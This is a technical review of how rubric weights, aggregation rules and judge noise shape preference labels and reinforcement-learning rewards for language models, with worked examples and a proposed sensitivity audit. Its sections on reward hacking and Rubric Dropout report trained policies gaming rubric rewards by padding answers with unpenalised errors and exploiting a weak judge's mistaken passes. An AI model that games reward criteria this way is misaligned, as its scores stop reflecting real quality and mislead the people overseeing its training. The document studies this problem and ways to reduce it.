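*Not All Criteria Matter* tested ICW on six benchmarks. The largest gain was on Precise-IF, a set of pairs about following exact instructions, where accuracy rose from 72.0% to 76.2%. The smallest was on Chat-Hard, a set of difficult chat pairs, where accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.8%, a difference of about six of the 456 pairs. Comparing the criteria two at a time seems to matter, because when the model compared them all in one query, accuracy on JudgeBench was 75.8%, slightly below the 76.2% for equal weights.

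The researchers chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark and don't mention using separate data to do it, which may have inflated the results. This tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gain over equal weights, because accuracy stayed fairly stable for every α they tried from 2 upwards, and ICW beat equal weights in 29 of 30 combinations of judge and benchmark. ICW's lead over the best rival method is less secure because it is only 0.2 to 1.3 points.

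URW gained up to 13.4 points over the usual setup of one prompt and equal weights. Part of that gain came from taking a majority vote over six paraphrases, so the table compares URW with equal weights applied to the same votes, where its gains were smaller.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *From Structure to Validity*. Their baseline was a flat list in which a model gives each criterion an importance score from 1 to 5. They compared it with whitened weights and with a tree, which groups the criteria under broader headings and combines the scores level by level. With the criteria and verdicts fixed, switching from the baseline to these alternatives changed accuracy by −1.67 to +0.27 points. They conclude that rubric design matters more than the final aggregation.

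Their baseline already used importance scores, so the experiment suggests that refinements add little once a rubric has rough weights, not that importance is irrelevant. This fits the results in *Not All Criteria Matter*, where whitened weights beat equal weights by 0.9 to 2.7 points.

A tree can still reverse individual preferences. With the medication rubric as a flat list, A beat B by 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose the first three criteria instead go under "medical content" and the other two under "style", with each heading worth half the score. A then earns 6/8 of the first half and nothing from the second, for a total of 0.375, while B earns 0.625.

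PointRubric's official weights come either directly from the rubric or from a fixed value for each type of criterion, according to *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* compared these weights with equal weights in ten settings. The official weights raised the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly in four settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two. But the test defines the correct ranking only by how many criteria each response meets, which favours equal weights, so it can't show whether the official weights reflect the criteria's importance.

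Changing the judge or the rubric can matter much more than changing the weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, the five judges' accuracy with equal weights ranged from 58.9% to 80.2% on JudgeBench but varied by only about three points on Chat-Hard. In Pan, Yang and colleagues' tests on RubricBench, replacing human-checked criteria with generated ones lowered one judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 50.1%. URW raised its accuracy with the generated criteria only to 51.5%.

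### The case for equal weights

Howard Wainer, in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), and Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), argued that equal weights often predict nearly as well as the best weights, and sometimes better than weights fitted to a small sample. Equal weights can do better in that case because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Both papers were about predicting outcomes, such as students' later performance, from several measures.

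The argument needs every measure to point in the right direction and to be on a comparable scale. It is strongest when the measures are positively correlated and the ideal weights are not too unequal. For uncorrelated criteria that vary equally, the formula for the R² between the equally weighted and ideally weighted totals simplifies to

R² = 1 / (1 + v²)

where v is the standard deviation of the ideal weights divided by their mean.

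If the largest ideal weight is r times the smallest, R² is at least 4r/(1 + r)². The last column gives the share of pairs that the two sets of weights would rank differently at that minimum if the totals were normally distributed.

| Largest weight divided by smallest | Lowest possible R² | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 23% |

Rubrics only partly meet these conditions. Writers can reword penalties so that passing a criterion is always good, but a generated criterion may still reward the wrong thing. Shen and colleagues discard any criterion that favours a weak model's responses over a stronger model's. Without such filtering, rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%, although misdirected criteria may not be the only reason for the drop.

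Correlation between criteria makes equal weights safe, but rubric writers often try to remove it. Pan, Yang and colleagues tell their rubric generator to make the criteria "as orthogonal as possible", so that each tests a separate quality. Some criteria even conflict, such as completeness and brevity.

Equal weights work worst when one criterion dominates. If one criterion deserves as much weight as 13 others combined, and those 13 deserve equal weights, R² is only 0.27. Shen and colleagues expect a model's weights to help in this case. Equal weights are therefore more defensible for a list of similar style points than for a medical rubric with one critical fact.

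Wainer and Dawes also judged weights by how well they predict across a whole population. But preference training uses individual pairs of responses, often similar ones from the same policy. A high correlation over all responses is only weak evidence that the weights rank these close pairs correctly.

### Accuracy and reversals

Average accuracy has the same weakness because opposite changes cancel out, as in the CDRRM experiment with deleted criteria. With ICW, the error rate on Precise-IF fell from 28.0% to 23.8%, so the verdict changed on at least 4.2% of the pairs. If there were no ties, it could have changed on as many as 51.8%, the sum of the two error rates.

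A change of 0.27 points, the best result in Qian and colleagues' experiment, could likewise conceal very few reversals or a great many.

Rao and Callison-Burch report both kinds of change for a different intervention, giving a judge five graded examples. On 819 chemistry criteria, the judge's accuracy rose from 78.0% without the examples to 80.7% with them, a net gain of 22 correct verdicts. But 86 verdicts (10.5%) changed, of which 54 improved and 32 became worse. These were verdicts on single criteria, not preferences between responses, so the proportion that changes may be different when only the weights change.

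Ties complicate the count because the ICW and URW experiments gave half credit for a tie, and equal weights produce many ties on short pass/fail rubrics. Suppose each of two responses has an independent 50% chance of passing each medication criterion. The results below compare equal weights with the rubric's weights over all 1,024 possible combinations of verdicts.

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
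| Both sets of weights prefer the same response | 67.6% |
| They prefer different responses | 4.3% |
| Only equal weights give a tie | 17.6% |
| Only the rubric's weights give a tie | 3.5% |
| Both give a tie | 7.0% |

The rubric's weights break ties left by equal weights far more often than they reverse preferences. If 73% of the broken ties went to the better response, accuracy would rise by about 4 points without any reversals. A 4-point gain can therefore come from breaking ties, from reversing wrong preferences, or from a larger number of reversals that correct some preferences and overturn others that were right. The published accuracies for ICW and URW don't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers could count each kind of change by recomputing the totals from the verdicts they already have.

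## How do unstable judgments affect a model trained on them?

Developers use rubric scores to train the policy in two main ways. In preference training, the developer uses the scores to label one response in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward. Shan and Shao also list vector feedback, which keeps the scores for each criterion separate, but GRPO needs a single number for each response.

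### Preference pairs

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe an earlier method that turns checklist scores into preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the model before training. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β(u − v))

Here u is the rise in the chosen response's log-probability since training began, v is the same for the rejected response, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The formula does not include the judge's margin, and u and v both start at zero, so at first every pair pushes them apart equally hard, however narrow the judge's preference was.

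In the medication example, A leads by 6 to 4 when the dose has a weight of 4, and by 4.1 to 4 when the weight is 2.1. Both margins produce the same label. At a weight of 1.9, the label flips, and the pair trains the policy towards the answer with the wrong dose.

Reversals do the most damage when they all go the same way. If random variation in a judge reverses 10% of otherwise similar pairs, those pairs cancel out another 10%, leaving 80% of the original training signal. But a change of weights that reverses one pair reverses every pair with the same difference vector. Equal weights favour B in every pair like the medication example, so collecting more of these pairs reinforces the wrong trade-off in the policy. Researchers have also found that rubric edits that pass benchmark checks can shift a judge's preferences on other tasks, and that this shift can carry over into models trained on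 those preferences.

### Small margins in GRPO

GRPO uses the scores, but it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small gaps. In a group of two, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give advantages of +1 and −1, the same as scores of 0.90 and 0.10. (With the sample standard deviation, the advantages are ±0.71 in both cases.) If the two scores are equal, both advantages are zero.

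The table applies this to a group of only the two medication answers. The last column gives A's normalised score minus the group's mean, which would be A's advantage without the division.

| Weight of the dose | A's points | B's points | A's advantage in GRPO | A's advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | +1 | +0.100 |
| 2.1 | 4.1 | 4 | +1 | +0.006 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
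| 1.9 | 3.9 | 4 | −1 | −0.006 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −0.071 |

Changing the dose weight from 2.1 to 1.9 barely affects the scores, but it reverses the advantage at full strength.

Other responses in the group can reduce this effect. If a group of four scores 0.90, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.10, the advantages are +1.41, +0.04, −0.04 and −1.41, so training treats the two middle responses almost the same. GRPO enlarges small margins most when all the responses score about the same, which can easily happen when the policy's answers to a prompt differ in only a few respects. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* found that 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, had the same verdict for every response in the group.

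Without the division, small gaps would stay small. But in the tool-calling experiment with GDPO, the version of GRPO that left out the division never learned the required format.

With a strong judge, random variation may matter less than the weights. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* collected three verdicts on each criterion, and an average of only 1.27% disagreed with the consensus. Repeating the verdicts can correct these errors, but it can't show whether a preference would reverse under slightly different weights.

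### Training with different weights

The ICW experiments in *Not All Criteria Matter* tested whether better rubric weights lead to a better policy. They trained three models with GRPO on real user prompts from WildChat, sampling eight responses per prompt. All three used the same rubrics, with GPT-4.1-mini judging each criterion, and differed only in those weights.

The first three columns of figures give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers. The last column covers all five measures from three benchmarks.

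| Policy | Before training | Equal weights | ICW | ICW's lead over equal weights, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 2.9 to 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 37.7 | 1.2 to 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 1.0 to 2.7 |

ICW beat equal weights in all 15 comparisons. For the smallest model, the paper highlights a 40.87% relative improvement over the untrained model with ICW, compared with 14.12% with equal weights. In absolute terms, ICW's lead over equal weights for that model is 4.5 points.

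The results have no error bars, so the one-point leads could be due to chance, although 15 wins out of 15 are hard to attribute to chance. A larger concern is that GPT-4.1 both set ICW's weights and judged the final answers, so some of the gain may reflect the criteria that model favors. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from reversing wrong preferences and how much from breaking ties.

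Gunjal and colleagues found implicit aggregation strongest overall in an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested it on HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The often-quoted gains from implicit aggregation, up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, are relative gains over a judge that rated responses without a rubric, not over explicit aggregation.

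The explicit version used only one hand-made set of weights, so its weaker result could come from those weights rather than from adding up verdicts. Another test by Gunjal and colleagues suggests that importance labels added little in this setting. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a policy trained with the labels scored 37.2% and one trained without them scored 38.8%, a difference the researchers regard as minimal.

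This seems to conflict with the ICW results, but the labels and the ICW weights came from different procedures, and the benchmarks differ. A rubric with poorly chosen weights may train a policy no better than an unweighted rubric would.

The choice of judge also affected the policy. Across judges of different sizes, policies trained with rubrics scored between 0.250 and 0.279, while policies trained on ratings without a rubric scored between 0.220 and 0.254. Rubrics raised the scores but narrowed the range between judges only slightly, from 0.034 to 0.029.

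### Importance and usefulness for learning

Even an important criterion has no effect on the advantages, and so gives the policy no training signal, when all the responses in a group pass it or all of them fail it.

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a criterion gives no signal because all the sampled responses get the same verdict. Across 1,300 prompts, all the responses passed the same 17–26% of criteria and failed another 20–33%, depending on the model and dataset. A criterion's weight had almost no correlation with how much its verdicts varied, and about half of the highest-weighted criteria gave no signal.

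The POW3R method keeps the rubric's weights but multiplies each one by a factor that depends on how much the responses differ on that criterion. The factor rises with the standard deviation of the verdicts, so it is highest for criteria that about half the responses pass. It stays between 0.67 and 1.5 and changes gradually over training. The method also gives every category of criteria, such as accuracy or style, the same total weight, so raising one criterion's weight lowers the weights of others in its category.

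The researchers trained three models on questions about images and three on HealthBench, with three runs per setting. They always scored the results with the rubric's original weights. POW3R raised scores by 1.6 to 3.1 points over a plain weighted sum. Giving the categories equal weight accounted for 0.8 to 1.7 points of the gain, and the changing factors added the rest.

POW3R did best in 24 of 30 comparisons, but only 12 of the 30 used rubrics, and it won 10 of those. The other 18 used external image benchmarks, and it won 14. With one model, the slower of the two fixed-weight methods needed 2.5 to 4 times as many steps as POW3R to reach the same validation score. The researchers checked progress only every 83 steps, so these ratios are rough.

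*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* goes further and leaves the rubric's points out of the reward. It treats the criteria like exam questions that all measure one hidden quality z. The probability that a response passes a criterion is

P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's wording, and training updates it with new verdicts. The reward is the value of z that best explains a response's verdicts, with a mild pull towards average quality.

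Two responses with equal points can therefore get different rewards, depending on which criteria they pass. Passing an additional criterion always raises the reward, so a response that passes every criterion another passes, plus at least one more, still ranks higher. But if all five medication criteria had the same difficulty and discrimination, B would beat A by three passes to two, whatever weight the writers gave the dose criterion.

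With Qwen3.5-4B, the method averaged 75.5 across four datasets when scored with the rubrics' own points, compared with 73.8 for ordinary GRPO and 74.7 for POW3R. It also led GRPO by 1.7 points in the share of criteria met. With two other policies, it was about level with GRPO on that measure (0.2 points behind with one and 0.1 ahead with the other). Each condition had only one training run, so the evidence that the method beats POW3R is weak.

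The method did make rankings less dependent on the exact list of criteria. The researchers ranked the same responses with random halves of each rubric and measured how well the rankings agreed. Compared with rubric points, the new reward raised the rank correlation by 0.5 to 3.6 points on three datasets and by 15.1 points on the fourth.

### When new weights change the goal

If the policy can eventually pass every criterion, changing the weights during training affects only how fast it learns and which criteria it learns first, because a response that passes everything has the highest score under any positive weights. If some criteria conflict, as completeness and brevity often do, or the policy can't meet them all, the best achievable response depends on the weights, so changing them also changes the goal of training.

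Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO divides that number out. Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R widens the average spread of rewards by 25–37% before GRPO's division, but the wider spread can't strengthen the advantages by itself. Any benefit has to come from changes in the relative weights of criteria on which responses differ, and those changes can also reverse preferences.

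Suppose the five medication criteria form one category and the group has 16 responses. Only B fails the dose and interaction criteria, while half the group passes each of the other three. If these pass rates stay the same, POW3R's factors settle at 0.85 for the dose and interaction criteria, which A passes, and 1.22 for the other three, which B passes. A's lead over B shrinks from 6–4 to about 5.1–4.9.

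A closer preference would reverse. If A passes one criterion with a weight of 0.55 and B passes another with a weight of 0.45, the same pass rates put B ahead by 0.54 to 0.46. Because the factors are limited, they can change the ratio between two weights in the same category by at most 1.5/0.67, or 2.24. A preference therefore cannot reverse in this way if the winner's points from contested criteria are more than 2.24 times the loser's.

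GDPO shifts the weights in the opposite direction from POW3R, making a rare pass count for more instead of less. Both methods have improved training in their designers' experiments, so a developer can't tell from the gains alone which reordering is right.

Tyagi and colleagues used the original weights for scoring, so their results show that POW3R improved performance on the original goal on average, but not whether the policy sacrificed particular criteria along the way. To find out, a developer can apply the original and the adjusted weights to the same verdicts throughout training and look at the pairs of responses that the two sets of weights rank differently. If the disagreements disappear as the policy improves, the adjustment probably affected only the speed of learning. If they persist among the policy's best responses, the adjustment is changing the goal.

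The item-response reward is harder to defend when criteria conflict, because it assumes they all measure the same quality. Its designers suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs might need several quality scores instead of one.

### Rewarding what a response includes

Even stable weights can train a policy badly if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require it to avoid something, such as a false claim, carried 8.6%. The imbalance was smaller on HealthBench, where the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

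The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts with GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly accurate judge. The model's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on criteria that called for including something, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on criteria that called for avoiding something. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

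On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Longer answers can score higher on a rubric while adding errors and padding that no criterion penalises.

The researchers caution that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. As training increased success on the criteria for including content, it also made answers longer and added incorrect claims, but they didn't vary the balance of weights to test whether the imbalance caused the decline.

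They also found that training can magnify a judge's mistakes. They looked at criteria that the policy had just begun to pass according to the judge. When the judge was the weaker GPT-4o-mini, all three stronger models at first rejected 39% of these new passes in medicine and 63% in science, weighted by points, and by the end of training they rejected 65% and 75%. When the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the figures stayed at 15–21% and 19–28%, with no upward trend. Training makes the kinds of response that earn undeserved passes more common, so a weak judge's errors don't simply average out.

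### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. At least three criteria always remain, and the judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same ones, so their scores stay comparable. The idea is that a trick for satisfying one criterion brings no reward on steps that omit that criterion.

The researchers trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, to score answers to benchmark questions outside the training data. When the 8-billion-parameter medical model was trained without dropout, Sonnet's score for it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives Sonnet's average score over steps 400 to 600.

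| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so the benefit came mainly from a smaller decline after the peak. Each condition had one run, but 11 of the 12 dropout averages were above the baseline and the other equaled it. Dropping 60% of the criteria was too much in the medical test and lowered the score by half a point.

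Yang and colleagues prove that, before GRPO's division, dropout on average only rescales the advantages, and that it adds the most noise to advantages that depend on a single heavily weighted criterion. When GRPO divides at each step, dropout does more than rescale. Suppose a group contains only the two medication answers and each step drops two of the five criteria. Of the ten possible selections, A wins under six, B wins under three, and one is a tie. A's average advantage is therefore (6 − 3)/10 = 0.3, compared with 1 under the full rubric. If A passed all five criteria and B passed none, A's average would stay at 1. In this small example, dropout restores some of the information about how secure A's lead is, which GRPO's division removes.

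Dropout also weakens preferences that the writers intended to be firm. All three selections that favour B omit the dose criterion, so A would win every time if that criterion always stayed in. A developer could therefore exempt critical criteria from dropout, although Yang and colleagues did not test this.

Dropout has less effect when a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria, because one copy often remains when another is dropped. At a dropout rate of 50%, dropping two copies independently removes both only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It improved the stronger judge's score further at every model size in both subjects.

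Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R in the medical setting, with its published settings. It averaged 27.0%, below the 28.2% for training without intervention, and was behind at every checkpoint they compared. They suggest that POW3R may put more weight on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. This is a reason to test reweighting on new prompts with a different judge. It doesn't refute the results of Tyagi and colleagues, who trained and tested on the same kinds of prompts and used OpenAI models as judges in both stages.

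### Penalising padding and errors

Dropout leaves the balance between inclusion and avoidance criteria unchanged on average, because every criterion has about the same chance of being dropped. A more direct remedy would be to give the avoidance criteria more weight. Ryu and colleagues tried this as a baseline in their medical experiments, using a language model to choose the larger weights.

GPT-5.4, without access to the rubric, compared each trained policy's answers with those of the untrained model. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained policy won.

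| Reward | RubricHub medical test | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weighted sum | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| More weight on avoidance criteria | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Overall preference from a judge | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Precision and coverage combined | 68.0% | 74.1% |

Reweighting hardly helped, and the answers stayed almost as long as before. One likely reason is that a larger weight affects only the faults a rubric already mentions. If no criterion penalises irrelevant advice, no choice of weights will discourage it.

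The method Ryu and colleagues recommend adds a measure of precision, the share of a response's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. It combines this with coverage, the usual weighted rubric score. In the simplest version the reward is

reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

For example, a long answer with coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.5 gets about 0.62, while a shorter one with coverage of 0.7 and precision of 0.9 gets about 0.79. The weighted sum alone would rank the long answer higher, so this reward reverses some of the rubric's rankings by design.

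In the medical test, the precision reward produced answers that were 62% shorter on average than those from the standard reward, while coverage fell from 35.7% to 32.5%. A variant that gave coverage somewhat more influence kept coverage at 35.8%. Rewarding the judge's overall preference won nearly as many comparisons but lowered coverage to 27.5%. The high win rates depend partly on GPT-5.4's bias toward concise answers, but the precision reward also did well with a different judging prompt, winning 84.8% of comparisons on the medical test and 88.6% on HealthBench.

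## Which sensitivity analyses should come before training?

Training a policy takes far more compute than recalculating a weighted sum, so it makes sense to look for unstable preferences before training. If the developer has stored the judge's verdict on every criterion, most of the tests need only arithmetic. MCDA analysts and statisticians who rank countries and universities have used such tests for decades.

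### What the established methods compute

A composite indicator, such as an index of countries' technological achievement, combines weighted indicators into one score, much as a rubric combines verdicts. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends two analyses. Uncertainty analysis measures how much a ranking varies when every debatable choice varies at once. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each choice contributes to that variation. The choices include which indicators to use and how to scale, weight and combine them.

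The handbook's worked example ranks 23 countries on eight indicators. Each simulation run picks a scaling method, an indicator to leave out (or none), a rule for combining the indicators, a weighting method and one of 20 experts. Most of the weighting methods use the chosen expert's weights. Countries moved an average of almost three places from the original ranking. The table shows how much of the variation in this average shift came from each choice.

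| Choice | Share of variance, acting alone | Share including interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for combining indicators | 25% | 43% |
| Indicator left out | 15% | 44% |
| Expert | 7% | 40% |
| Weighting method | 4% | 33% |
| Scaling method | 0% | 1% |

The second column adds up to more than 100% because an interaction counts towards every choice involved in it. The weighting method has little effect on its own, as the first column shows, but a considerable one in combination with other choices. The percentages depend on which alternatives the analyst includes, and a simulation that treats all those alternatives as equally likely can't show which is right.

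Monte Carlo weighting varies all the weights at once and recomputes the ranking for each random draw (Butler, Jia and Dyer, *Simulation techniques for the sensitivity analysis of multi-criteria decision models*, 1997). Nishizaki, Katagiri and Hayashida describe the three kinds of draw in *Sensitivity analysis incorporating fuzzy evaluation for scaling constants of multiattribute utility functions*: completely random weights, random weights that keep an agreed order of importance, and weights from a distribution that represents the answers people might give. Because the simulation only samples weightings, it can miss a rare one that reverses a preference. The linear programs for necessary preference find such a weighting if it exists.

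*SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) presents stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, a method that doesn't require decision-makers to state any preferences. For each option, it computes the range of weightings that would make that option the best (the acceptability index) and the typical weighting within that range (the central weight vector). It also computes a confidence factor, which indicates whether the data are accurate enough for a decision.

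For two answers and all possible weightings, the acceptability index is the share derived earlier, 31% for medication answer A and 69% for B. The central weights are new information. Averaging all the weightings that favour each answer gives the following:

| | Dose | Interaction | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical weights that favour A | 32% | 32% | 12% |
| Typical weights that favour B | 15% | 15% | 24% |

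Someone who prefers B would typically have to give brevity more weight than a correct dose. A pharmacist can reject that priority without choosing exact weights, even though B has the higher acceptability index.

Later work compares two options using the pairwise winning index, the probability that randomly drawn weights favour one over the other. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) notes that the index depends on the distribution from which the analyst draws the weights.

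### Stated weight and actual influence

A criterion's weight can differ greatly from its influence on the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure influence as the expected share of the variance in the total score that would disappear if the criterion were fixed. When the relationship between the criterion and the total is linear, this share equals their squared correlation.

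In their example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. The scores on all three vary equally, but the teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7. Publications then have an influence of 0.23, while teaching and administration each have an influence of 0.66. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

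Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps between weight and influence in published indices. The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and income per head a weight of 33%, but their influence was nearly the same, at 0.81 and 0.84. Changing the weights can't always correct such a gap. For four of the five weighted sums that Paruolo and colleagues checked, no set of positive weights would have produced the stated importance.

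In a pass/fail rubric, a criterion's influence also depends on how many responses pass it. If the medication criteria are independent and half of all responses pass each one, the dose criterion accounts for 62% of the variance in total scores. If 95% of responses give the correct dose and the other pass rates stay the same, its share falls to 23%, and the interaction and doctor criteria account for 31% each.

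Low influence is not necessarily a fault. The dose criterion has little influence in the second case because most responses get the dose right, but a response that gets it wrong still loses 4 points. Raising the criterion's weight to restore its influence would be a mistake. Low influence is more worrying when responses differ on an important criterion but other, correlated criteria outweigh it.

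### An audit in seven steps

These methods can be combined into an audit that starts with the cheapest tests.

| Step | Input | Output | New judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the weights and their admissible range | The writers' judgments | A set of admissible weights | None |
| 2. Count dominated pairs | Stored verdicts | Share of preferences that no positive weights can reverse | None |
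| 3. Vary the weights | Verdicts and admissible weights | Critical changes and reversal rates | None |
| 4. Drop, merge and duplicate criteria | Verdicts and the rubric | Preferences that depend on how the list is written | Only for reworded criteria |
| 5. Change the response group | Responses and the scoring formula | Preferences that depend on other responses | None if the judge scores each response separately |
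| 6. Repeat and paraphrase judgments | A sample of pairs | The judge's own reversal rate | Thousands |
| 7. Train a small policy under two weightings | Two admissible weightings | Differences in what the policy learns | Up to millions |

For example, 1,000 prompts with eight responses each and ten criteria per rubric require 80,000 verdicts and produce 28,000 pairs of responses. An ordinary computer can test all these pairs under 1,000 sets of weights in seconds or minutes.

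### Recording the weights and counting dominated pairs

The writers should set the admissible range before they see which preferences it leaves open. Otherwise they may narrow it until the results look stable. They should record each weight, its lowest and highest acceptable values, who chose it and how, and any agreed order of importance. If several experts weight the rubric independently, their weightings can serve as the admissible set, as in the OECD handbook's example. The handbook advises using no more than 10 to 12 criteria when experts divide a fixed number of points among them, because longer lists become mentally taxing. A longer rubric could first be divided into groups.

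Counting the dominated pairs shows how much the weights can matter. If verdicts were independent coin tosses, one response would dominate the other in 41% of pairs with five criteria but in less than 4% with 14. Real verdicts are usually correlated, which raises both figures, so developers need to measure the share in their own data. Reporting it separately for each type of prompt is best, because a high average could hide, for example, a set of medical prompts in which almost every pair involves a conflict.

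### Reversal rates for the medication answers

The next step is to use the formulas derived earlier to calculate the critical weight changes for pairs that dominance does not settle. For the medication answers, these are a 50% cut in the dose weight or errors of 20% in all five weights.

Neither number measures how common the damaging weightings are. To estimate that, the developer can compute a reversal rate, the share of admissible weightings that produce a different winner from the rubric's own weights. Two free R packages make this fairly easy. Van Valkenhoef's *smaa* runs the acceptability analysis, and its companion *hitandrun* draws random weights that satisfy linear limits. With 1,000 draws, an estimated rate of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

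The medication preference can be nearly certain or wide open, depending on what the writers have agreed.

| What the writers agree on | Weightings that reverse the preference for A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| The dose has 30–50% of the weight, each other criterion 10–25% | 33% |
| Each weight is within 50% of the rubric's | 9% |
| The full order of importance | 1% |
| Each weight is within 25% of the rubric's | 0.05% |
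| The dose outweighs the doctor and plain-words criteria together, and the interaction weighs at least as much as length | 0% |

The preference for A is necessary only in the last line. The line above it shows why a worst-case test can be too strict for some purposes. Errors of up to 25% can reverse the preference, but only about one random draw in 1,900 does so, because nearly all the errors have to favour B at once. However, the writers' errors may share a cause, so both the worst case and the reversal rate are worth reporting.

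No theory sets the rate at which a preference becomes too unstable to use. A limit of 5% or 10% is only a judgment, and it should be stricter where a wrong preference could cause harm.

An average over all pairs also doesn't show how reversals are spread across draws. An average rate of 10% may mean that each draw reverses a different tenth of the preferences, or that one draw in ten reverses all of them. Training uses a single weighting, so in the second case the policy could learn the opposite of what the writers want. To distinguish the two, the developer can apply the same draws to all pairs that share a rubric and report the largest share of preferences that any single draw reverses. When each prompt has its own rubric, the developer can instead use draws that vary the weight of a whole category, such as style.

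### Changing the criteria and the response group

Dropping each criterion in turn shows which preferences depend on it. Some preferences should depend on one criterion, so the rubric is working as intended if removing the dose criterion puts medication answer B ahead. A reversal is a warning sign when the change should make no difference, such as merging two near-duplicate criteria or splitting one without changing its meaning or total weight. Duplicating a criterion is a useful stress test for generated rubrics, which may already contain unnoticed copies.

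A developer can also use the same stored verdicts to compare aggregation rules, such as a weighted sum with and without a gate on the dose. In the handbook's example, the aggregation rule had more influence than any other single choice, so a developer should vary it as well as the weights. Because choices interact, some of the random draws should combine new weights with a dropped criterion.

The fifth step is needed only if the judge sees several responses at once, or if the scoring formula or training algorithm rescales criteria within the group. A simple test is to add a copy of a losing response and see whether the winner changes. Cabral and colleagues include this check, based on Belton and Gear's example, in *Scikit-Criteria*, an open-source Python library. A developer should also add a clearly worse response and remove responses one at a time, since judges may differ in how they react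 to these changes.

### Judge noise as a baseline

A reversal rate is easier to interpret alongside how often the judge's verdict changes when the same comparison is repeated. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each choose the better response in the same 29 pairs, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair.

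The instability was very uneven across pairs. The median pair had a flip rate of 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, but eight of the 29 pairs exceeded 20% with each judge. Two runs disagree more often than these flip rates suggest. If 20% of verdicts on a pair go against the majority, two runs chosen at random disagree 32% of the time, ignoring ties.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable output, lowered the average flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each majority came from only 20 runs, or to the step-by-step instructions that the second prompt added.

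| Number of runs in the majority vote | Agreement with the 50-run majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 3 | about 90% |
| 11 | about 95% |
| 20 | about 97% |

For the 15 least stable pairs, even 90% agreement took 15 runs. Agreement here means only that the judge would repeat its verdict, which could still be wrong.

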